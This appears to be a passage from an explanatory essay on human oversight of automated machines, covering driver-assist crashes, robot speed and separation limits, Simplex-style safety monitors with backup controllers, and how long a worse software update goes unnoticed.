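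The problem extends beyond Tesla. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) covers the San Antonio crash and another in Philadelphia, both involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Three people died in the two crashes, and neither the drivers nor the automation braked. The NTSB found that Ford's driver monitoring had failed to detect glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures.

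At the NTSB's hearing, chair Jennifer Homendy described hands-free driving systems as conveniences rather than safety improvements. According to the Associated Press' *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, she said people who use them are much more likely to focus on their phones or screens. The United States still had no clear government standards for the systems.

### Absent, inattentive and uninformed overseers

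A machine can lack an effective overseer for different reasons, and each needs its own remedy, but crash reports often group these failures together as human error.

Some vehicles carry nobody whose job is to supervise them. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently fitted steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who sees a hazard can't steer or brake in the usual way. On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into how Tesla had certified that the cars meet federal safety standards. Better driver-monitoring cameras can't make these cars safer, because nobody on board can take over. Safety has to come from the machine, its operating limits and any remote staff.

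In Tempe, Uber had assigned someone to supervise the car, but she wasn't watching. Shorter shifts, a second person and a camera that detects when the supervisor looks away can all help. So can giving the supervisor real work, which is the purpose of the period of manual control that Bainbridge suggested.

An overseer can also be attentive but uninformed. A Tesla driver peering into fog doesn't know that the cameras have missed a hazard, and a driver who has accidentally switched off the automatic steering doesn't know that they now have to steer. Many of the drivers who crashed in Volvo's experiment knew the rules but misjudged what the car would do next. A camera that checks whether drivers' eyes are on the road would not detect any of these problems. These drivers need a car that shows what it has detected and what it is about to do, early enough for them to act. Bainbridge asked for automatic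 systems that "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until it is too late to recover.

The causes can overlap. The Tempe operator was inattentive, but even if she had looked up 2 seconds earlier, she would have had no indication from the car that the software had misclassified the woman or was about to withhold braking. Investigators who considered only her phone use would miss this lack of warning, as would a company that responded only by dismissing her.

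### The moral crumple zone

When an organisation keeps somebody formally in charge of a machine that they can't effectively supervise, that person can still be blamed if it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, which The Straits Times quotes. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the company and its technology rather than the person, whether or not anybody intended this.

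The Tempe crash partly fits the description. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. The operator broke a clear rule by streaming television while in charge of a test car, and she bears some responsibility. But Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the car, seldom checked the recordings and had already caught 18 other operators using their phones, so it had good reason to expect that an operator would stop watching the road.

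It is useful to ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have failed too. Volvo's experiment suggests that more than a quarter of ordinary drivers might miss a hazard of that kind even after instruction and reminders, so blaming one of them would explain very little. The Philadelphia driver, however, was drunk, using her phone and travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and most drivers would have done none of these things. The NTSB still found faults in the monitoring system, and her responsibility for the crash should not conceal them.

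If a company can wrongly blame each accident on a careless supervisor, it also has less reason to pay for a second supervisor or redesign the alarms, so the next supervisor works under the same conditions.

### Driverless cars with few crashes

One objection to human oversight itself is that, if people are as bad at watching reliable machines as this evidence suggests, it may be safer to build a machine that doesn't need watching and have no one at the controls. Waymo's robotaxis come close to this, because remote staff answer the cars' requests for help but do not watch each car continuously.

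Waymo's driverless cars have a good record on ordinary days. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covered driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries. These differences are strong evidence against any claim that a machine is dangerous merely because nobody is watching it.

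The comparison has limits. Waymo employs the researchers, although the journal's reviewers examined their methods. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles is too few to show whether the cars also prevent deaths. The injury rate also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a collision, such as the delay to an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

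People also oversee these cars. They choose where the cars may drive, test the software before release, study what went wrong and can suspend the service. The cars can stop and request help without relying on a passenger to notice a problem. Their safety record therefore supports combining human oversight before and after the drive with a car that can respond to problems itself during the drive.

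Uber's test car had an operator because its software could not yet be trusted to drive alone, and its designers relied on her to handle the hardest emergencies. Removing her would have made the car more dangerous, even though she was barely watching. An empty driver's seat is defensible when a company has designed the car to manage without a driver and has evidence from that car, on the roads where it will operate, that it does. Waymo's figures aren't such evidence for a Cybercab, and a certificate that the vehicle meets equipment standards wouldn't show how well its software drives.

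## Slowing the machine, or guarding it with a faster automatic check

When a supervisor would act too late, engineers can slow the machine until people have time to intervene, or fit an automatic safeguard that reacts faster than any person. Many machines that can hurt people need some of both, because slowing a machine only helps if someone is watching it, and a safeguard doesn't protect against hazards its designers overlooked.

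### Limits on speed, force and sudden changes

At half its usual speed, the pallet vehicle takes twice as long to reach a worker and needs only a quarter of the braking distance. A speed cap reduces output more when more of the job consists of movement. Suppose a robot arm spends 6 seconds of a 10-second cycle moving and 4 seconds gripping and releasing parts. At a quarter of its speed, the cycle takes 28 seconds and output falls by 64%. If the arm slows down only when somebody is nearby, which happens a tenth of the time, output falls by about 6%. This smaller loss is a good reason to pay for sensors that detect people reliably.

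A force cap gives nobody more time to prevent contact. It makes the contact itself tolerable, so that a late reaction does less harm. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how engineers turn a force limit into a speed limit. They treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k that must absorb the energy of the collision without exceeding a maximum force F. The highest permitted speed is then

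v = F ÷ √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/(robot's moving mass) + 1/(body part's mass)

With invented but plausible values of a 150-newton force cap, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a 10-kilogram robot and a 2-kilogram body part, the speed limit is 0.52 metres per second. A 100-kilogram robot could move almost as fast, at 0.48, because the light body part bounces away. If a table behind the body part stops it from moving, the limits fall to 0.21 metres per second for the light robot and 0.07 for the heavy one. A force cap therefore slows a robot most where a heavy one could trap somebody, and it offers little protection if the robot is holding a blade.

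Safety standards make the same distinction between a blow and a clamp. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and requires companies that install such robots to measure contact forces. It also defines "reduced speed", at most 250 millimetres per second, as a safety function. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separating robots from people will often remain the better choice for fast work.

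Engineers can also limit how quickly a setting may change. For example, a learning component might control the temperature of a chemical reactor that runs at 70°C and suffers damage above 90. If the component may raise the temperature by no more than half a degree a minute, operators have 40 minutes to catch a mistaken change to 100 before the reactor passes 90. The limit also slows correct changes. Engineers can reduce this delay by limiting only changes in the dangerous direction, so that the component may still cool the reactor as fast as the equipment allows. They also need to set a maximum temperature, because a series of small, permitted steps can eventually reach any temperature.

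### The distance between a robot and a person

For robots that work beside people without a fence, engineers calculate how close a person may come before the robot has to stop. The method appeared in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification better known as ISO/TS 15066. The required separation S is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is the distance a person moving at speed v_h covers during the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The second is the distance the robot moves at speed v_r before it starts braking, and S_s is its stopping distance. The remaining terms are margins. C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it, Z_d for errors in the person's measured position, and Z_r for errors in the robot's position.

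Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres, and the robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking, for a total of 0.89 metres before margins. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses margins of 8, 2 and 2 centimetres, which would bring the total to 1.01 metres.

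The person's own walking accounts for more than two-thirds of the 0.89 metres. Slowing the robot helps mainly because a slower robot stops sooner, which gives the person less time to get closer. If the braking rate stays the same, the distances before margins are:

| Robot's speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.31 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.09 m | 0.49 m |
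| 1 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.89 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.80 m | 1.92 m |

By the same formula, relying on a person to stop the robot requires a larger separation. If a colleague took one second to press the button, instead of the sensor's 0.1 seconds, the separation required at 1 metre per second would grow from 0.89 to 3.23 metres.

The calculation depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, uses 1.6 metres per second for walking, including for newer sensors that monitor a three-dimensional zone. A worker who runs at 3 metres per second needs a distance of 1.45 metres, not the 0.89 metres calculated for walking. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 metres per second because its workspace was small. That may be reasonable for somebody seated at a bench, but it would be a poor assumption beside a corridor.

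This formula is more binding now than it was in 2016. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, covers robot applications and the cells they operate in. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard puts the separation formula in a normative annex, so a company that claims to meet the standard has to apply it. ISO's catalogue still lists the 2016 specification as published, but has marked it for revision since June 2025.

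In a survey of German firms that install robots, 75% said that safety standards limit what robots working beside people can achieve. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites that survey and examines one source of lost output, the size of the protective zone. A large zone lets the robot move fast, but people walking past keep entering it, and each intrusion stops the robot. A smaller zone causes fewer stops but requires a slower robot or harder braking. Which size produces more parts per hour depends on how many people pass.

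Bajrami and colleagues mounted a camera at two working cells and recorded where people stood over several shifts, and whether they were using the cell or passing by. Software replayed these movements against each zone that satisfied the separation formula and chose the zone that would lose the least time. In one cell, it proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells, but confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data.

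The camera software contains learning components, but they never control the robot. Every candidate zone already satisfies the formula, and a safety engineer reviews each proposal, so a tracking error should make a zone less productive, not unsafe. Still, the researchers found no customers beyond the two companies. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to reopen a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests.

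A robot can also adjust its speed continuously. Parma, Tonola and colleagues argue in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) that standard systems halt unnecessarily because they assume a person keeps moving at constant speed. Their software also uses the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance that would remain between person and robot if the robot began to stop. On a real robot arm, the better of their two versions slowed the robot as needed and kept it close to its planned path. This improvement depends on predicting people's movements correctly, and a person who has just slowed down may still lunge for a falling part.

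### Hold points and narrower conditions

At a hold point, the machine waits for a person's approval before it continues. The person can take as long as they need, provided that the machine can wait safely. For the pallet vehicle, a sensible hold point would be just before it lowers a load from a high rack over an aisle where people walk. To be of any use, the hold point would have to come before the forks start to tilt.

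Hold points make vehicles wait and take up human attention. If 60 vehicles each reach a hold point four times an hour and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals occupy two people full time, so the company needs at least three to keep the queue short. If there were a hold point at every junction and each vehicle reached 40 an hour, approvals would occupy 20 people, who would probably soon approve without looking. Hold points therefore belong before the few steps that nobody can undo.

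Engineers can instead narrow a machine's operating conditions, for example by letting the pallet vehicle run only at night or only on dry floors. This removes some hazards rather than allowing more time to respond to them, but it reduces the machine's working hours and flexibility. Somebody or something also has to detect when the conditions no longer hold, such as when there is a puddle on the floor.

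The limits can also tighten after a fault. *Cyber–Physical Systems* (2026), a tutorial from the Technical University of Dresden, gives the example of a car that limits itself to 80 km/h after its antiskid control fails. The lower speed lets the driver reach a garage, whereas an immediate stop could leave the car in a motorway lane.

### When stopping is dangerous

All these limits work best if the machine has a safe state, a condition it can enter and hold without causing harm. For a robot arm in open space, that is usually standing still. But an arm pressing someone's hand against a table has to release the hand, because standing still prolongs the injury. Switching off the power may be even worse if the gripper then drops its load.

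An aircraft in flight cannot stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell more than 2,700 metres in under 10 seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, less than about 900 metres above the ground. The safe state here was level flight away from the ground, and the aircraft needed active control to reach and hold it.

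Nuclear plants have a similar difficulty, because a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Hugues and Cancila (2022), in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, describe the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which a relief valve received a command to close but stayed open. The control panel showed that the command had been sent, not the valve's actual position, so the operators made wrong decisions. A designer who relies on a safe state therefore needs a sensor that confirms the machine has reached it.

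A stopped machine can also block the way, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco did. The designer of a pallet vehicle should therefore ask whether it might stop in front of a fire exit, and whether it could still move slowly aside if its main computer failed.

Hugues and Cancila point out that established safety standards assume that a system can reach a safe state or that an operator can take over. They argue that this assumption no longer holds for machines that act too fast for people or can get into more situations than people can track. If stopping isn't safe and nobody can take over in time, designers have to provide another controller that can.

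### A simpler controller in reserve

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues proposed such an arrangement in the 1990s, called the Simplex architecture. Its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, now often a learning component, that normally runs the machine;
- a simpler backup controller that engineers can check thoroughly;
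- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

In a talk, Sha (2022) explained why the backup has to be simple. To certify flight software, engineers need an analytical model of how the aircraft will behave, and code simple enough to check mathematically and test nearly exhaustively. Learned software meets neither requirement. With Simplex, engineers certify the monitor and the backup, and assume the learning component may fail at any time.

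The monitor has to switch while the backup can still save the machine, which is earlier than the moment when something goes wrong. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but no brake can prevent the crash. The monitor must keep the machine within the smaller set of recoverable states, those from which the backup can avoid harm. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule in a form that amounts to this:

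- predict the machine's state one control cycle ahead if it follows the learning component's command;
- if that state is recoverable, pass the command on;
- otherwise, use the backup's command.

The prediction matters because one bad command could move the machine from a recoverable state to a hopeless one before the next check.

The rule is easy to work out for a pallet vehicle whose backup only brakes. At 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the vehicle needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks 20 times a second and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the vehicle may travel another 0.3 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor must take over when a stationary obstacle is 2.3 metres away. A remote supervisor who needs 5 seconds to respond would have to start at 12 metres. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.6 metres per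 second, the monitor must take over at about 5.7 metres, because the person covers 3.4 metres while the vehicle stops.

The monitor does not have to identify the obstacle. If it stops the vehicle for boxes as well as people, the vehicle will still stop when the learning component mistakes a crouching worker for a box. The main advantage of this arrangement is that it is easier to establish whether a laser scanner and a brake will work than whether the learning component will recognise every person.

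For other machines, the recoverable states are much harder to determine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that how well engineers can describe these states limits every method of deriving a safe switching rule. If they leave out recoverable states, the monitor interferes unnecessarily, and if they include unrecoverable ones, it hands over a machine that the backup can't save.

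### A pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) built the arrangement for two real machines, one of which has no safe way to stop. On each machine, a single chip ran two isolated sets of programs. One contained the neural network, and the other contained the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to the motors, so a crash or intrusion on the network's side could not directly move the machine.

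The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving the arm, and it sends a new command every 4 milliseconds. The researchers trained a small neural network in simulation to do this. As a backup, they used a conventional controller whose behaviour they could analyse.

The monitor combined the angles and speeds of the pole and arm into an instability index. An index of 0 meant perfect balance, and 1 marked the edge of the region where the researchers had calculated that the backup could still recover. When the index reached 1, the monitor switched to the backup. It returned control to the network only after the index had fallen below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the two controllers alternate rapidly and destabilized the pole. The monitor also checked that the network's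 commands were arriving on time.

When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network's commands moved it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pendulum, and then returned control to the network. The slowest of 10,000 timed cycles took 3.98 of the permitted 4 milliseconds, so a larger network would need faster hardware.

The researchers left out the one-step prediction because the timing was so tight. They argued that their recoverable region was a cautious estimate and that the problem had never occurred in their tests. To check the estimate, they simulated states along the region's edge while varying the pendulum's physical properties by 5%, and the backup recovered every state they tried. They acknowledged that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

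The other machine was a small four-wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre course in the laboratory's corridors. A neural network steered it using distances from a laser scanner, which updated ten times a second. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outermost zone limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second, an obstacle in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre per second, and an obstacle in the innermost zone stopped it. A person had to acknowledge each stop before the network could drive again, so there was a hold point on restarting.

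| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The rover drove at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s | The zones slowed it in steps and it stopped before the wall |
| Normal run with the network driving | It finished the course without a safety stop |
| Somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it | It triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds |
| A simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands | It weaved, the zones limited its speed, and it finished without a stop |

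In these tests, the monitor never missed an obstacle or stopped the rover without cause. The tests show that the arrangement works on ordinary hardware and that a backup can take over within milliseconds. But we can't infer from them how often it would fail, because Nesti and colleagues present examples of each situation rather than failure rates over many runs, and no people crossed the rover's path. Three of the seven researchers have ties to Accelerat, which makes the software that isolated the two sides.

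The researchers weakened the rover's protection at the sides by making the zones there smaller, because full-sized zones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only about 2 metres wide. They justified this by noting that the network could not command more than 1 metre per second, but the simulated attack removed that limit. Although the rover still finished, its protection to the sides depended partly on the network that the monitor was supposed to guard against.

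### False trips and missed hazards

Needless stops are a common complaint about automatic safeguards, and even a very low error rate can produce many. A monitor that checks 20 times a second makes 576,000 checks in an eight-hour shift. If it is wrong once in 100,000 checks, it needlessly stops the vehicle about six times per shift, or about 230 times across a fleet of 40. If a person has to acknowledge each stop, the safeguard takes up attention it was supposed to free. People may then widen the monitor's limits or bypass it, much as Uber delayed its test cars' braking for fear of false alarms.

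Sudden braking can also cause an accident. The Dresden tutorial describes intervention as the riskiest phase of automatic protection because the machine's decision then directly affects the physical world. Hugues and Cancila warn that a fault detector can create new faulty behaviour when the system reacts to a problem that doesn't exist.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce unnecessary stops in self-driving cars. An earlier design paired the car's learned perception with a simple laser-based obstacle detector that could only order a full stop, which could seriously reduce performance even when the learned software was working correctly. In the new design, when a proposed action would break a safety limit, the safety layer sends that limit back to the learned software, which gets one chance to propose another action. If that also fails the check,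 the safety layer takes over. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the safety limits, assuming that the check is sound and that the car starts in a state from which a safe action exists.

Missed hazards are more dangerous than false trips and harder to count. A monitor can only respond to what it measures. The laser-based detector in the earlier design detects obstacles but doesn't distinguish a child from a bin, so it can't slow the car in case a child runs. It also detects an object reliably only if the object is tall enough for its distance. Suppose it is certain to detect a 30-centimetre object from 4 metres away but a 20-centimetre one from only 2. A pallet vehicle that must stop for the taller object could drive at up to 2.7 metres per second, but one that must also stop for the shorter object could drive at only 1.9. Whoever sets the safe speed therefore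 has to decide first what size of object the vehicle must stop for.

A monitor can also fail at the same time as the component it guards. If each misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both miss the same one only once in a million. But if half of the learning component's failures come from a dirty sensor that the monitor also uses, both miss about one in 2,000. Nesti's rover had this weakness because its network and monitor used the same laser scanner. The researchers recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. A second kind of sensor would often add more protection than a better algorithm.

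### Monitors that learn

A hand-written monitor misses hazards that nobody thought of, so some engineers want the monitor itself to learn. They train it on the machine's normal behaviour, and it raises an alarm or intervenes when something looks different. According to the Dresden tutorial, such monitors should find many more faults, including unforeseen ones. Its example of a ship that learns to avoid collisions and keeps learning at sea is conceptual, not an experiment. The tutorial also lists new risks, including added complexity, more ways for attackers to get in and decisions that nobody can explain.

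A learned monitor brings back the problem that Simplex was meant to avoid, because engineers cannot check it thoroughly, especially if it keeps learning in service. It might also come to classify a slowly worsening fault as normal, much as a human supervisor does.

A learned monitor can still be useful if its mistakes can't remove existing protection. For example, it might slow the pallet vehicle when the camera picture looks unfamiliar, while a conventional monitor stops the vehicle at 2.3 metres regardless. A mistake by the learned monitor would then cause a delay but leave the conventional monitor in place. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, recommend layers of this kind. The outer layers may contain learning components and should work so well that the simple last layer rarely acts, but the last layer is responsible for safety.

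Safety certification rules generally forbid a safety layer from using learned outputs that can't be verified. Bansal and colleagues argue for a limited exception that lets a car's safety layer use lane boundaries detected by the learned software. They examine whether lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, the function being guarded, so that an error in finding obstacles can't spread through lane detection. An error in finding lanes could still misdirect the car, as it could without the safety layer. The exception therefore doesn't extend to letting learned software decide which obstacles are real.

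### Assessing risk while the machine runs

Fixed limits have to suit the worst conditions, so they are too strict most of the time. Schneider and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, propose that machines continuously assess the current risk and their own capabilities, and adjust their limits to both. One part of the software estimates the risk, for example from the weather, the road layout and how other road users are likely to move. Another tracks what the machine can do, based on things like how well its sensors and brakes are working.

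A wet floor might halve the pallet vehicle's braking rate to 0.5 metres per second squared. To stop within the same 2.3 metres, it would have to travel at about 1.4 metres per second instead of 2. A system with fixed limits would either hold the vehicle to 1.4 metres per second even on dry floors or let it drive too fast on wet ones.

The approach is particularly useful when machines from different makers work together. Schneider and colleagues describe a baler that controls the speed of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use or how reliable its controls are. Safety experts therefore certify each machine in advance with a set of guarantees that hold if the connected equipment provides certain guarantees of its own. When the farmer connects the two machines, their software compares these guarantees and sets, for example, a maximum speed.

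Most of the evidence so far is designs and prototypes, and the researchers call their scheme a vision. Underestimating the risk is also more dangerous here than with fixed limits, because the machine speeds up when its risk estimate is low. The researchers leave open whether engineers can make the learned models in such a system as dependable as conventional safety software. Until they can, a run-time risk assessment should adjust the machine's speed only below a fixed maximum.

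### Choosing between the two

An automatic safeguard suits hazards that develop quickly, that a sensor can measure directly and that a simple action can avert, such as hitting an obstacle or flying into the ground. Slowing the machine suits hazards that take judgement to recognise and leave people enough time to exercise it, such as a chemical process whose readings are all within limits but together look wrong to an experienced operator. An automatic monitor can't check for this kind of problem until somebody has worked out which combinations of readings indicate it.

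The pallet vehicle needs both an automatic monitor and slower operation. The monitor should stop the vehicle before it hits anything, since no supervisor can do that reliably at 2 metres per second. The vehicle should also slow down near people, because the monitor may miss a low object, and wait for approval before it lowers a load over a busy aisle.

The learning component also needs to work well even when it has a good safeguard. Hobbs and colleagues say that a safeguard should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it. If a component makes the monitor intervene every few minutes, it is likely to eventually do something unsafe that the monitor misses. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly treats safeguards as a complement to testing and verification, because none of these can anticipate everything a machine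 will meet in an open environment.

A safeguard still depends on human judgement. As with the eye laser, engineers exercise it beforehand, when they choose how fast a person might walk, how small an obstacle matters and how many needless stops are acceptable. Unlike the operator in Tempe, they have time to think, calculate and ask colleagues to check their work. But they must imagine the emergency instead of seeing it, and a wrong number affects every vehicle that uses it. Their judgement can also go out of date. If the warehouse starts stacking pallets higher and the vehicles have to brake more gently to keep the loads from falling, 2.3 metres is no longer enough. The monitor will keep using that figure until somebody changes it.

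## The pace of learning and software updates

People's knowledge of a machine goes out of date when developers change the machine, as well as when its surroundings change. Suppose a supervisor approves every load that a pallet vehicle lowers over an aisle, and watches it drive in between. After two months they know that it slows well before each corner, and they reach for the stop button if it doesn't. Then an update makes it brake later. The supervisor either stops it needlessly or learns to wait, and the next update may arrive before they have worked out what is normal. Nobody has had time to review how the machine's behaviour has changed, even though an attentive person has supervised every action. The company is much like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, who realised too late that he should have stopped production.

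### One turn of the cycle

An update starts with data from machines in use or from a simulator. Developers retrain the learned component on this data, test it, release it and monitor it, which gives them data for the next update. Software can do much of this unaided, but people have to decide what counts as a failure, which conditions to test, whether the remaining failures are tolerable and when to withdraw a version.

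In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues went through most of this cycle with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers. The testers in Berkeley did not know which images Boeing had used for training, so they could not tell in advance where the gaps might be. They simulated more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds in different weather and at different times of day. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In the tests, it started up to 8 metres off the centreline and had 10 seconds to get within that limit. It did so and stayed there in only 55% of the runs, and in 9% it left the runway.

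These figures showed that the system performed poorly but not why. When the testers plotted the results, they found failures in the early morning, on clear afternoons and where another runway crosses. The clear afternoons were puzzling because the light was good. Comparing the images, the testers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run then succeeded, so the fault lay in the network, not the steering.

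The team retrained the network on the same number of images from a wider range of conditions. The success rate rose to 82% or 83%, depending on how they sampled the images, and the better version left the runway in only 0.6% of runs. Light and clouds no longer caused trouble, but the aircraft still couldn't handle the crossing runway, so the team had to prepare another training set with extra images from that stretch. Anyone who approved the first retrained version based on its average score would have missed the crossing-runway problem.

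Such a review takes skilled people a lot of time, so a company can overload its reviewers just as it can overload a control room. If each review occupies the team for two weeks and developers produce an update every week, utilisation is 200% and the backlog grows without limit. Combining updates reduces the number of reviews but makes a new fault harder to trace to its cause.

### Drift, updates and learning in service

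A component that stays fixed after release can still lose accuracy through drift. For example, the warehouse may switch to shinier plastic wrapping, and a network trained on dull pallets may start to misjudge the pallets' edges. A review of software changes would not reveal the problem, because the software has not changed. Staff have to look for drift by comparing the component's inputs and results with those from the time of its release.

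The way people use a machine can shift too. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to get better performance. Its example is an aircraft that taxis using a camera system, like TaxiNet. To free the runway sooner, operators might let the aircraft stray further from the centreline in clear weather, or wait longer before disengaging the camera system when it seems unreliable. If nothing goes wrong, people stop seeing the smaller margin as a violation. The aircraft then appears safe but operates at a higher risk than anyone approved.

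A periodic update changes a machine's behaviour on a known date and under a version number, so people can compare the machine before and after. The update can correct drift, but retraining may also change how the component responds to situations unrelated to the reason for the update.

When vehicles learn in service, their software has no fixed update date. If each of twenty vehicles adjusts its braking to the floors and loads it meets, they all become slightly different, and the company can learn little about the others by testing one. It can make the vehicles comparable again by saving a copy of the learned software at intervals and letting them use only copies that have passed a test. This turns continuous learning into a series of updates, whose frequency the company can choose.

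### How long a worse update goes unnoticed

Suppose the twenty vehicles together move 1,000 pallets a day, and 1 move in 10,000 ends in a dropped load. An update doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000. Staff who count dropped loads need enough moves to tell a worse version from bad luck. Assume that they know the old rate well and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm about an update that is no worse. They also want an 80% chance of noticing a doubled rate. For rare failures, the normal approximation gives the number of moves as

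n = [(1.645√p₀ + 0.842√p₁) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old failure rate and p₁ the new one, and the two constants come from the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.0002, n is about 80,000. In that many moves, the old version would drop about 8 loads and the new one about 16, and staff would raise the alarm at 13. At 1,000 moves a day, this takes 80 days. Smaller changes take far longer to detect:

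| New failures per 10,000 moves (old rate: 1) | Moves needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6.4 million | 17 years |
| 1.5 | 290,000 | 9 months |
| 2 | 80,000 | 80 days |
| 5 | 7,800 | 8 days |

If the developers release an update every week, eleven newer versions will have replaced this one before the 80 days are over. They therefore never verify any version in the field, and would probably notice a problem only if a version failed about five times as often. A week without a drop is weak evidence that a version is safe, because one with the doubled rate still has a 25% chance of completing 7,000 moves without dropping anything. Pooling data from several weeks could show that failures have risen since the spring, but not which update was responsible. If every vehicle learns separately, staff can't pool data across vehicles. Each makes only 50 moves a day, so detecting a doubled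 rate in one of them would take more than four years.

The number of actions that a worse version carries out before anybody detects it is

actions exposed = operating rate × detection delay

The single warehouse makes 80,000 moves (1,000 a day for 80 days) while staff collect the evidence. Halving the operating rate doesn't reduce this total, because collecting the same evidence then takes 160 days. Pace matters once people also need time to investigate and withdraw the update. Forty such warehouses make 40,000 moves a day, so staff have the evidence in two days. If the response takes another five days, the warehouses make 200,000 further moves, for a total of 280,000. Over those seven days, the bad version would drop 56 loads and the old one 28. In a single warehouse, a five-day response adds only 5,000 moves. A company with a large fleet therefore gets its evidence sooner but has to act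 on it much faster.

Counting common warning signs as well as failures also shortens the delay. Denney and Pai propose safety indicators that state a quantity, a threshold and the number of operations over which to count. One of their examples allows at most one sideways departure from the runway in a million taxi operations. An aircraft with twice that risk would still pass about 40% of the time, which is a good reason to have indicators for the protective measures too, as they propose. One such indicator is how often the aircraft fails to disengage its learned camera system when it should. If hard braking in the warehouse rises from 1 in 100 moves to 2 in 100, staff need only about 800 moves to notice. But a warning sign is useful only if it increases with the danger, and a vehicle that has become worse at detecting people may brake hard less often.

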